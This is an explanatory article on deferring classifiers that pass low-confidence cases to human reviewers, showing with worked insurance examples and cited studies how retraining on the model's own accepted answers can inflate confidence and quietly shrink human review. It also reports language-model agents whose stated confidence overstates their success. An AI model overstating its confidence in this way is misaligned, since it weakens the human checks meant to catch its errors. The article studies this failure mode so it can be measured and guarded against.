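# How human oversight can fade when a deferring model retrains on its own accepted outputs

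## What is a deferring model, and how does it come to train on its own answers?

A deferring model is a machine-learning system that answers some cases and passes the others to a person, or sometimes to a stronger model. Passing a case on is called *deferral*. Organisations build such systems when they have more cases than their staff can review, such as insurance claims, injury reports or photographs from wildlife cameras. People handle the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. This human oversight can fade over time because organisations retrain their models, and the cheapest labels for the next training run are the answers the model has already given.

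### A claims classifier and its first retraining

An insurer might use a classifier that answers "pay" or "refuse" for each claim. The classifier also gives a *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The insurer sets a *confidence threshold* of 90% and sends any claim with a lower confidence to an adjuster. If the confidence is 90% or higher, the insurer acts on the answer without human review, and that answer is an *accepted output*.

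The example is invented, but *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a similar real system, in which language models extract facts such as injury severity from claims files. Experts agreed with more than 95% of the extractions that had a confidence above 0.85 and with about 85% of those between 0.70 and 0.85. Extractions below 0.70 went to manual review.

Here are ten claims from the invented insurer. The last column shows what a panel of experts would find if they later checked all ten. The insurer does not normally have this information.

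| Claim | Model's confidence | Who decides | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | model | right |
| 2 | 98% | model | right |
| 3 | 96% | model | **wrong** |
| 4 | 95% | model | right |
| 5 | 92% | model | right |
| 6 | 85% | adjuster | right |
| 7 | 80% | adjuster | **wrong** |
| 8 | 75% | adjuster | right |
| 9 | 70% | adjuster | right |
| 10 | 60% | adjuster | **wrong** |

The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that go to a person, here five in ten, or 50%. The remaining share is the *coverage*. The *accepted error rate*, known in the research literature as selective risk, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here one in five, or 20%.

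*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. This model's accepted outputs have an average confidence of 96% but an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 16 points. On the deferred claims, its average confidence is 74% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 14 points. The average of such gaps, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is 15 points here. Ten claims are far too few for a serious estimate.

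A separate property, *discrimination*, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them. That fraction, 0.67, is the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Calibration can change without changing discrimination. A neural network usually computes raw scores and then turns them into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a single number, the *temperature*, makes all the probabilities sharper (if the number is below 1) or flatter (if it is above 1). At a temperature of 0.6, claim 6 moves from 85% to 95% and claim 7 from 80% to 91%, so both now clear the threshold. The answers, their ranking and the overall accuracy of 70% stay the same. But the deferral rate drops from 50% to 30%, and the accepted error rate rises from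 20% to 29%.

Real systems can be overconfident or underconfident. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when language-model agents can work without review, the agents succeeded on 85.6% of the cases they answered "yes", with an average stated confidence of 0.894. On cases they called medically ambiguous, they succeeded only 33.6% of the time, but their stated confidence still averaged 0.797. The industrial inspection system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) was underconfident. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, it sent 237 of 270 test images to human review. On 223 of those, its confidence was between 0.60 and 0.90, averaging about 80%, and it was right every time. Reviewers would have checked 235 correct answers to catch two errors. The system's operator has good reason to want fewer deferrals, and raising the model's confidence would be an improvement.

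A *retraining round* is one cycle of deploying the model, collecting labels and training again. To retrain on the ten claims, the insurer needs a label for each. The adjuster has supplied five. For the other five, the insurer uses the model's own answers because it has no others on file. A *pseudo-label* is a model's prediction used as if it were the correct label.

If the adjuster made no mistakes, nine of the ten labels are correct. The wrong one is for claim 3, where the model was wrong at 96% confidence. Training on that label pushes the model further towards the same mistake on similar claims. Machine-learning researchers call it *confirmation bias* when a model strengthens its errors by training on its own wrong pseudo-labels. The older psychological term means something else. An adjuster could correct the mistake only if the model's confidence on a similar claim were below 90%, and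 the retraining has made that less likely.

### Deferring on confidence alone

The figure of 90% need not be arbitrary. The theory goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers with a "reject option", and later work continues it under the names rejection learning and selective prediction. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give Chow's rule in its plain form: defer when the model's expected error exceeds a fixed cost of asking. If *p* is the probability that the model's best answer is right and *c* is the cost of a review, with a mistake costing 1, the rule is

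defer when 1 − *p* > *c*.

If a review costs an insurer a tenth as much as a mistake, then *c* = 0.1, and its model should defer whenever *p* is below 0.90.

When the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", a 90% confidence threshold sets two cut-offs on the probability of "pay". The model refuses automatically at 10% or less, pays automatically at 90% or more, and defers to the adjuster in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) lets the two cut-offs vary separately and balances accuracy against the cost of review. In the paper's simulations, more review sometimes adds almost no accuracy.

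An organisation can also find its threshold by trial. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics receives short written accounts of workplace injuries ("slipped on wet floor and fell") and gives each one standard codes for details such as occupation, type of injury and part of the body. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how a panel of experts first recoded 1,000 cases as a gold standard. The bureau then tried every threshold from 0 to 100%, using the computer's code above it and the human code below it, and compared the mixture with the experts' codes. According to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), the system assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014, 90% in 2019, 65% in 2020 and 89% in 2023. In a newer bureau system that codes household expense diaries, an estimated 10 to 20% of the entries that reach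 the machine-learning step go to a person, according to the bureau's *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026).

The *p* in Chow's rule is the true probability of being right. A deployed model supplies only an estimate of *p*, so the rule is only as good as that estimate.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule doesn't account for who receives the deferred case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued in *Predict Responsibly* that it should. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma. A threshold rule sends those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

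Their proposal, *learning to defer*, changes one term in the quantity that training minimises. Let *s* be 1 when the model passes a case on and 0 when it answers. Rejection learning adds up, over all cases,

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (a fixed penalty),

while learning to defer adds up

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss on that case).

Unlike the first sum, the second therefore requires a record of how people did on individual cases. Madras and colleagues also proved that when the person's loss is the same on every case, the two objectives coincide for a suitable penalty, so rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer.

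This goes most of the way to explaining when confidence alone is enough. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied cascades, in which a small model defers to a larger one, but the formal problem is the same with a human expert at the end. The best possible rule is to defer when

(probability that the second decision-maker is right) − (probability that the first is right) > *c*.

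If the second decision-maker is equally likely to be right on every case, no rule does better than deferring when the model's own chance of being right falls below a threshold. More generally, such a threshold is optimal exactly when sorting cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by the model's advantage over the second decision-maker.

Suppose the model is right on 70% of hail claims and the adjuster on 95%, while on disputed whiplash claims the model is right 60% of the time and the adjuster 50%. A threshold rule defers the whiplash claims first, even though the adjuster is better than the model on hail and worse on whiplash. Jitkrittum and colleagues found similar problems with specialists who are good at only part of the work. They also found problems with noisy labels, where nobody can do better than chance on some cases and deferring them wastes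 effort. The remaining cause of failure is distribution shift, when new cases differ from the training data and the model's probabilities no longer match its accuracy as they did before.

People are not equally reliable on every kind of case. In Measure's comparison with the gold standard, the bureau's manual process gave the right code for the affected part of the body in 84.6% of cases, but for the type of event in only 52.2%. Reliability can also depend on the deferral policy itself. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received, though it does not call the result conclusive. Current research addresses such complications. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) bases deferral on an expert's record of right and wrong answers, so that the policy can adjust as the expert's accuracy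 changes. The method in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) chooses both the expert and the information that expert receives.

Deferral still depends on the model's own probability. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) writes the optimal policy as a comparison of the model's expected loss with the expert's, so an error in either estimate can make the comparison wrong. If retraining makes the model's estimate of its own accuracy too high, a learned deferral policy that uses this estimate will keep too many cases. A fixed threshold has the same problem and illustrates it more simply.

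### Four sources of labels for the next round

What matters most for a retrained system is where the labels come from, especially the labels for accepted cases. There are four main designs.

In the **human-label design**, only people's answers enter the training set. A data-quality system for the CMS particle detector at CERN, described in *Towards automation of data quality system for CERN CMS experiment* (2017), worked this way. Its classifier handled clearly good and clearly anomalous samples automatically, and the system retrained it each time an expert labelled one of the samples in between. Sometimes a stronger model does the labelling instead. In the commercial document classifier presented in *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), a large language model judges the uncertain minority of documents, and its verdicts are added to the training data. According to the paper, many firms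 avoid automatic retraining because such a model "can silently get worse".

Human labels are not perfect either. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* (Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of a Canadian injury classifier and found that some coders had filed accidents at the entrance of a building as indoors and others as outdoors. The design's bigger drawback is that the insurer learns the true answer only for claims the previous model deferred. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data in which the true answer is recorded only for cases that earlier decisions picked out.

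The **mixed design** fills that hole with pseudo-labels, so the model trains on people's answers for deferred cases and its own answers for accepted ones. The insurer above used this design, and it is the one in which oversight might fade.

Researchers have deliberately built models that train on their own answers. In *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had people label the images on which the model was least certain, gave pseudo-labels to the many on which it was most certain, and trained on both. They did this because a deep network needs far more examples than the few uncertain ones people have time to label. As precautions, they erased the pseudo-labels after each fine-tuning step and returned the images to the unlabelled pool, so that a wrong label did not become permanent, and they made the confidence requirement stricter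 as training went on. They expected more images to pass the threshold over time and took this as a sign that the classifier was improving. That may well be right, but the temperature example shows that the same increase can occur without any improvement.

A deployed system does not take the first precaution by default. Once the insurer has paid claim 3, the model's "pay" is stored in the claims database with the adjuster's decisions, and unless somebody recorded who made each decision, the next training run treats them alike.

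The clearest field case is *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which used camera-trap photographs from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The researchers trained a first model on 26 categories, then gave it a second batch covering 41, as if a new season's pictures had arrived. The model accepted its own answers for 78.7% of the new training images, and 92.4% of those answers matched the existing labels. People labelled the rest, and the researchers retrained the model on both sets of labels. Its accuracy, averaged over the categories, was 77.2%, against 75.8% for a conventionally retrained model with human labels for every image. The new method also included a technique for rare species, so the gain cannot be credited entirely to the model's own answers, but one round of training on them did not ruin the model.

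Miao and colleagues then ran the system on 623,333 new images, of which it again accepted 78.7%. Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen accepted answers and found 88.6% correct. This kind of check is a *random audit*, in which humans review a random sample of accepted outputs regardless of the model's confidence. Both the images and the judges differed from those behind the earlier figure of 92.4%, so the drop is not evidence of drift. But an error rate of 11.4% on some 490,000 accepted images means that roughly 56,000 wrong labels would enter the next round of training. The researchers recommended repeating the random audit to keep errors from propagating through repeated training.

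The **self-label design** removes people and trains only on pseudo-labels. Few organisations would choose it for claims, but it matters because a mixed design approaches it as its deferral rate falls towards zero. Almost four-fifths of the Gorongosa system's labels were already pseudo-labels.

In the **outcome-checked design**, an accepted output becomes a training label only after something outside the model confirms it, such as a program passing its tests or a predicted equipment failure happening. For the insurer, the check might be an appeal or a fraud investigation. These checks are limited because a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused may complain, but one it wrongly paid almost certainly will not.

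The three other designs are useful for comparison because each changes the labels that the model supplies to itself. It is an open question whether, over many rounds, the model in the mixed design becomes confident faster than it becomes accurate, so that fewer claims reach an adjuster while a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. If that happens, it is also an open question what would stop it.

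## When is a falling deferral rate a warning sign?

A falling deferral rate is a warning sign when the accepted error rate rises at the same time. The insurer can read its deferral rate from its logs, but it learns the accepted error rate only if somebody checks accepted answers. Checking takes adjusters' time, so the insurer may be tempted to judge a retrained model by its deferral rate alone.

### Three reasons for the same fall

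If the deferral rate drops from 80% to 70% after a retraining round, the model may have become more accurate. For example, if it has learned to read repair invoices, it can settle claims that used to be doubtful, and its higher confidence on them is justified.

The deferral rate may also have fallen because the cases became easier. After a hailstorm, for example, an insurer receives thousands of nearly identical claims for dented car roofs, and the model would have handled most of them alone even before retraining.

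The deferral rate may also fall because the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate. This happened in the insurer example, where a lower temperature raised the model's confidence above the threshold on two more of the ten claims.

The deferral rate is the same in all three situations because it measures how many cases the model defers, not which ones. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the extremes for a small model that defers to a larger one. Every review is useful if the small model defers only cases it would have got wrong, but if it defers only cases it would have got right, the pair is no more accurate than the small model alone.

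Checking accepted answers against the truth reveals inflated confidence. If the model is well calibrated, no more than 10% of the answers it accepts at a 90% threshold should be wrong, however many it accepts. The insurer can also run the old model on the new claims to tell whether the model has improved or the claims have become easier. If the old model also defers fewer of them, the claims have changed. The checked answers then show whether the new claims are actually easier or the model is just more confident about them.

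### A worked example of inflated confidence

In this hypothetical example, a model chooses between "pay" and "refuse", so its confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly over that range, so it is right on 75% of all cases. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the fifth of cases where it is most confident and defers the other 80%. Its confidence on the accepted cases averages 0.95, so 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

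The *log-odds* of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.197. Suppose a retraining round multiplies every log-odds by 1.25 and changes nothing else, which is the same as applying a temperature of 0.8. A case now clears the 0.9 threshold if its original log-odds were at least 2.197 / 1.25 = 1.758, or an original confidence of 0.853. The model's answers to cases at that original confidence have not changed, so they are still right only 85.3% of the time.

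The deferral rate is the share of cases below the new cut-off, (0.853 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 70.6%. The accepted cases now run from 85.3% to 100% true accuracy, so their average error is half of 14.7%, or 7.35%. Repeating the multiplication gives these figures:

| Retraining rounds | True accuracy at the threshold | Deferral rate | Accepted error rate | Wrong accepted answers per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
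| 0 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 10 |
| 1 | 85.3% | 70.6% | 7.35% | 22 |
| 2 | 80.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 39 |
| 3 | 75.5% | 51.0% | 12.3% | 60 |
| 4 | 71.1% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 84 |
| 5 | 67.3% | 34.5% | 16.4% | 107 |

In every row, the model is right on 75% of all cases and ranks them in the same order. But after five rounds, adjusters see fewer than half as many claims as before, and more than ten times as many wrong answers go out unreviewed. The model's average confidence on accepted cases has risen from 95% to 98%, so an insurer that watches only confidence and deferrals would think the system was improving. The factor of 1.25 is arbitrary, and how much language models sharpen when they train on their own answers has to be measured.

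Checking only the overall error rate of accepted cases could miss the problem in the early rounds. If the insurer requires that rate to be below 10%, the model passes after both the first and second rounds. But the cases added in the first round have an average error rate of 12.4%. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the insurer should have sent every one of them to an adjuster. The problem starts with cases just above the threshold, and the safe cases further up keep the overall error rate below 10%.

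Real retraining rounds probably combine improvement with overconfidence. Suppose the model improves, so that its chances of being right now spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 and its overall accuracy rises to 80%. With calibrated confidence, it would defer 75% of cases, and 5% of its accepted outputs would still be wrong. If the same round also multiplies the log-odds of its confidence by 1.25, it defers 63.2% of cases, and 7.35% of its accepted outputs are wrong. The deferral rate has fallen almost 17 points from its original 80%, but only 5 of those points come from the model's improvement. A test of overall accuracy would show a clear gain without revealing that overconfidence caused the other 12.

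The insurer can therefore measure the earned part of the fall. It can use checked answers to find the threshold at which the new model's accepted error rate equals the old model's, then compare the new model's deferral rate at that threshold with the old model's deferral rate. The old and new rates are 80% and 75% in the mixed case, and both are 80% in the pure inflation case.

### Error–coverage curves

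The same distinction is visible on an *error–coverage curve*, which plots the accepted error rate against coverage as the threshold falls from 1. The curve shows every available trade-off between the work the model takes on and the mistakes it makes, and the threshold determines which point on the curve applies.

For the model in the table, the curve is a straight line on which the accepted error rate is a quarter of the coverage. The rate is 5% at 20% coverage, 16.4% at 65.5%, and 25% if the model answers everything. Inflated confidence moves the insurer along this line but doesn't change the line. The model that really improved has a lower line, with an accepted error rate of a fifth of the coverage.

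Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the mirror image of this curve, which plots accuracy against coverage. They compare it with the curve of a perfect ranking, which places every right answer before every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, a model that is right on 75% of cases could accept 75% of them without error. They show that rescaling confidence does not change the curve if the order of cases stays the same. With more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can reorder cases, but the effect is small. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, adjusting the temperature improved calibration but barely changed the curve. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the curve because the average ranked cases differently.

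Good ranking doesn't make a fixed threshold safe. AUROC is the same in all six rows of the table, while the accepted error rate more than triples.

The same confidence value can mean very different things in models of similar accuracy. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested three small language models that scored students' conversations about maths problems and passed doubtful decisions to larger models. All three were right on between 88% and 92% of 2,100 decisions. For each system, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with human scorers close to the larger model's. The chosen thresholds were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.99, with deferral rates of 7%, 47% and 13% respectively. The model with the 0.99 threshold reported an average confidence of 0.994 when the human scorers agreed with each other and 0.980 when they disagreed, and no threshold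 brought that system within the target. Burleigh concludes that a poorly calibrated model will probably need labelled data to reset its threshold in each new deployment. A retrained model should also have its threshold reset with labelled data, because 90% confidence may not mean the same thing as it did in the old model.

Agents are a harder test because a failed task can look like a finished one. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by operating simulated apps. The agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.72. This rose to 0.86 when each model could see a record of its earlier attempts on similar tasks, with the confidence it had stated and whether it had succeeded. When Gemini 3.5 Flash used this method and withheld the 10% of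 attempts with the lowest confidence, the success rate of the rest rose from 80.5% to 89.2%.

Withholding a fixed share of cases requires only a good ranking, but withholding every case below a fixed score also requires well-calibrated scores. On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on a quarter of the tasks. When the researchers asked the model to judge its completed attempts in a separate call, its scores ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the expected calibration error was 39 points. With so few successes, most of that error must be overconfidence. An operator who accepted every attempt above a plausible score could therefore let through many failures.

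### Why unchecked cases cannot settle the matter

An insurer can't determine its model's accuracy by studying unreviewed claims instead of checking answers, however many claims it has, unless it assumes something about how the claims have changed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that this limit applies to a model that meets a new mix of cases, even with complete knowledge of the old labelled cases and the new inputs. The same change in incoming claims could mean that more of them are valid, or that similar claims have become more common for some unrelated reason, and the model's error rate would differ between the two. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that, in a related problem, additional unlabelled cases give a more precise picture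 of the inputs but cannot reveal which of the possible labelling patterns produced them.

Under suitable assumptions, a model's confidence can provide good estimates of its accuracy. Garg and colleagues chose a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of cases above it equalled the model's accuracy. They then used the share of new data above that threshold to estimate accuracy there. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. Anyone who is optimistic about a falling deferral rate is also inferring accuracy from confidence, because they assume that more confident answers mean more correct ones.

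But their model was frozen and only the cases changed, whereas retraining changes the model. In the illustrative example, their method would set the threshold at 0.625. If the insurer kept that threshold through five rounds of inflation, estimated accuracy would rise from 75% to about 92% while actual accuracy stayed at 75%.

Something similar happens in test-time adaptation, where a model updates itself on unlabelled data as it arrives. In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) show an image classifier whose confidence rose as its accuracy fell, while its answers became concentrated in a few categories. They also tested using a model's confidence scores to estimate its accuracy during adaptation. With one adaptation method on a ten-category image set, the estimate was off by about 6 percentage points when the model adapted to one kind of image corruption at a time, and by 41 when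 it adapted to 15 kinds in succession.

Lee and colleagues propose a different estimate that also needs no labels. It mainly measures how often the model's answer changes when random parts of the network are switched off, and it corrects for answers that are concentrated in a few categories. Its average error was much smaller than that of the alternatives, though in one setting it was still off by 20 points. An insurer could use such an estimate as an alarm, but would still need checked answers to know whether the estimate's assumptions hold for the insurance claims it handles.

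### A fall the system has earned

Deferrals can also become rare for good reasons, and in some settings researchers can prove it. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts with no knowledge and receives cases one at a time. For each case, it either pays an expert for the correct label or guesses. When it guesses, it gets no feedback on whether it was right and adds nothing to its data.

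Their most cautious method, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier, treats each case as a point in space. For each label, it forms the *convex hull* of the points the expert gave that label, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. If a new case falls inside a hull, the classifier gives it that hull's label. Otherwise it defers to the expert. If the true region for each label is convex, each hull stays inside its region, so the classifier never assigns a wrong label.

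In one dimension this is easy to follow. Suppose a single damage score decides every claim, and the expert pays all claims below some cut-off that the system doesn't know. If the expert has paid claims with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, a claim at 0.3 must be payable too. After *n* payable claims, their scores divide the payable range into *n* + 1 gaps that are equally likely, on average, to contain the next payable claim. Only the two outermost gaps lie outside the hull, so the chance that the next payable claim needs the expert is 2/(*n* + 1) on average. Summing over *T* cases and *N* labels, Réveillard and colleagues prove that

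expected number of expert calls ≤ 2*N* ln(*T* + 1).

With two labels, that is at most about 28 calls in the first 1,000 cases and 46 in the first 100,000. The deferral rate falls almost to zero, while the accepted error rate stays at zero.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the expert is never wrong. If an adversary chose the cases, it could place each new one in the middle of the remaining gap, and the system would have to keep asking or guess with even odds. If an adjuster pays even one claim far above the cut-off, the "pay" hull stretches over claims that the insurer should refuse, and the classifier stops asking about them. The injury coders at the Bureau of Labor Statistics were far from error-free.

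High dimension is a further obstacle, because in *d* dimensions the bound on expert calls grows like the *d*-th power of ln *T*, and the hulls cover little of the space until the number of labelled cases is exponential in *d*. The language models in the paper's experiments represent each question with 784 to 4,096 numbers. For such data the researchers offer a looser version that also guesses when a case lies outside every hull but much closer to one than to the others. On a set of Quora questions with 1,103 possible labels, where a wrong guess was penalised ten times as heavily as an expert call, this version had the lowest total penalty of the four methods they compared, but they have not proved a limit on its mistakes.

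In both versions, every label comes from the expert. If the cautious classifier added its own guesses to its data, nothing would change, because each guess already lies inside a hull. The looser version's guesses can lie outside, so adding them would stretch the hull towards cases that no expert had seen and allow guesses still further out. Expert calls would become rarer with either version, but with the looser one this would be partly because the system had treated its own guesses as evidence.

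Zhang and colleagues observed a comparable effect without any retraining, when they gave language models graded records of past attempts. When another language model did the grading and agreed with the true grades 91% of the time, the record kept most of its value. When the grades came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, the record made things worse on questions where the vote had settled on a wrong answer, raising the model's confidence by 13 to 25 points compared with a record of true grades.

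## Why would training on its own accepted answers make a model more confident?

Training makes a classifier assign more probability to the labels in its training set. When those labels are the model's own top answers, training makes the model more confident in answers it already gives.

### How labels move confidence

The usual measure of fit is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If the model gave the label 92%, the loss is 0.08, and if it gave the label 8%, the loss is 2.53. *Gradient descent* calculates how quickly the loss rises or falls as each of the model's adjustable numbers changes, then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

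Some claims are so alike that the model answers "pay" on all of them with the same confidence *p*. If the model's true accuracy on such a group is *a*, then "pay" is right for a share *a* of the claims. Ren (2025) shows in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores is the prediction minus the label. For the log-odds of "pay", the slope is therefore *p* − 1 when the label is "pay" and *p* when the label is "refuse".

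If an adjuster labels the claims correctly, the average slope is

*a*(*p* − 1) + (1 − *a*)*p* = *p* − *a*.

When confidence is higher than accuracy, this is positive and training lowers the confidence. When confidence is lower than accuracy, training raises it. Learning stops at *p* = *a*, where the group is perfectly calibrated. (If the adjuster makes mistakes, learning stops at the share of claims on which the adjuster agrees with the model.)

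If the model labels the claims itself, every label is "pay" and the slope is

*p* − 1.

The formula no longer contains the accuracy *a*, so training raises the model's confidence by the same amount whether the model is right on 99% of these claims or on 60%. Because the slope is negative at any confidence below 100%, learning stops only when confidence reaches 100%.

The push weakens as confidence rises, from 0.08 at 92% to 0.01 at 99%. If nothing else affects the group, going from 95% to 99% takes about ten times as much training as going from 92% to 95%. How far confidence rises in a retraining round therefore depends on how long the insurer trains, and on whether it uses techniques that keep the model's weights small.

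### Two overconfident groups

Suppose the insurer's model answers "pay" on a group of vandalism claims and a group of theft claims, and is right on 60% of each. Its confidence is 85% on vandalism and 92% on theft. With a threshold of 90%, an adjuster decides the vandalism claims and the model decides the theft claims on its own.

The table shows what happens when each training step moves a group's log-odds by the full slope and the groups don't affect each other. The last row shows what would have happened to the theft claims if an adjuster had labelled them.

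| Claims | Labels from | Starting confidence | After 1 step | After 10 steps | Training stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | adjuster | 85% | 81.5% | 63% | 60% |
| Theft | model | 92% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Theft | adjuster (hypothetical) | 92% | 89.3% | 65% | 60% |

The model is more overconfident on theft (by 32 points) than on vandalism (by 25), yet training corrects the error on vandalism and increases it on theft. A single training step on human labels would have taken the model's confidence on theft claims below the threshold, and an adjuster would have reviewed them from then on. Retraining can correct overconfidence only on claims where the model's confidence is below the threshold, so whether an error gets corrected depends on the same confidence that is wrong.

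So far, though, the deferral rate hasn't changed, because the insurer had already accepted the theft claims and the vandalism claims are still below the threshold. The rate falls only when deferred cases cross the threshold, and some will cross for good reasons. If the model is 85% confident on a group of claims where it is right 95% of the time, training on human labels will raise its confidence to 95%, and the insurer can safely stop reviewing those claims.

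Other types of claim will cross the threshold by luck. Suppose the model is right on 85% of storm claims, an adjuster labels 25 of them in each round, and retraining sets the model's confidence to the share of those 25 on which it was right. In about one round in four, the model will be right on at least 23 of the 25, and its confidence will go to 92% or higher. The model then labels the storm claims itself, and its confidence on them can only rise. Otherwise, the claims stay with the adjuster, who labels another 25 in the next round. Over five rounds, the chance that the storm claims cross the threshold is 77%. This will happen less often if the insurer keeps its old human labels in the training set, although each new batch of pseudo-labels dilutes them.

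### Spillover between similar cases

In a real network, groups of cases do affect each other because the network uses the same weights for all of them. When training changes the weights to fit a theft claim, the model's confidence on other claims changes too.

Ren breaks this effect into parts. For two possible answers and a small step, the change in the log-odds of case *o* after training on case *u* is approximately

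−(step size) × *k*(*o*, *u*) × (prediction on *u* − label of *u*).

The factor *k* measures how similarly the two cases' scores depend on the weights. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a 4 noticeably changed the network's probabilities for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed them for a 0.

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, tested this more systematically. They trained networks on two artificial datasets and measured how the distance between two points correlated with how much a training step on one changed the prediction for the other. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so the effect faded steadily with distance. In networks without nonlinear units, they were only −0.48 and −0.14. The pattern was reliable enough to sort images. While a network learned to tell mammals from vehicles, He and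 Su recorded which mammal images affected each other most and used this to separate cats from dogs.

Spillover can help the insurer. Suppose there are as many vandalism claims as theft claims, and a step on either group moves the other's log-odds half as far as its own. The theft claims' own pseudo-labels push their log-odds up by 0.08, but the adjuster's corrections on vandalism push the theft log-odds down by half of 0.25, or 0.125. The model's confidence on theft therefore falls from 92% to about 91.4% after three steps, though it never drops below the threshold. It then starts to rise again, because the adjuster's labels have removed much of the error on vandalism, which weakens the corrections.

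Spillover most easily raises confidence on deferred cases where the model is well calibrated. Suppose the model is 88% confident on burglary claims and right on 88% of them. The human labels have no effect on its confidence at first, because *p* − *a* is zero. If there are twice as many theft claims as burglary claims and spillover is still one half, the pseudo-labels on theft raise confidence on burglary above the 90% threshold on the fourth step. The adjuster then stops seeing burglary claims, although the model is wrong on 12% of them. If there were only half as many theft claims as burglary claims, the human labels would keep confidence on burglary below 90%.

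The ratio of accepted to deferred cases therefore matters, and it changes as the system runs. Once a group of cases crosses the threshold, it gets pseudo-labels instead of human ones.

Spillover can also lower confidence. A "pay" label on a theft claim makes "pay" more likely on similar claims, so the model becomes less confident on those where its answer is "refuse". In Ren's demonstration, the step on the 4 likewise raised the probability of "4" for the image of the 9. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (2024) proves a theorem about a simple classifier with two input features. As self-training rotates the boundary between the two answers, the classifier becomes more certain about inputs in some regions and less certain about inputs in others. In some regions its uncertainty first falls and then rises. Whether an insurer's deferral rate goes up or down depends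 on how many cases sit near the threshold, which answers the model gives on them and how strongly they affect one another, so it has to be measured.

### Why self-training need not sharpen a model

There is also a good argument that a model can train on its own answers without becoming more confident at all. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, make it for language models, which usually produce answers by sampling: an answer with a probability of 8% comes up 8% of the time. Suppose the labels are exact samples of this kind. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's weights and *p*(*y*) for the probability of answer *y*. The slope of ln *p*(*y*) is the slope of *p*(*y*) divided by *p*(*y*), so averaging over the samples gives

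Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so the pushes from the different answers cancel.

If the model labelled 100 of the theft claims by sampling, it would label about 92 "pay" and 8 "refuse". Each "pay" label pushes the log-odds up by 0.08, for a total of 7.36. Each "refuse" label pushes them down by 0.92, also for a total of 7.36. Labels that go against the model's usual answer are rarer, but each one moves the log-odds further because the model gave it a lower probability, so the two totals balance.

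This identity holds for any network, any number of possible answers and any level of accuracy. Self-training therefore doesn't sharpen a model by itself, so any sharpening must come from something else in the training procedure. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening of a small language model to cutting off unlikely words during sampling and to training on each answer twice.

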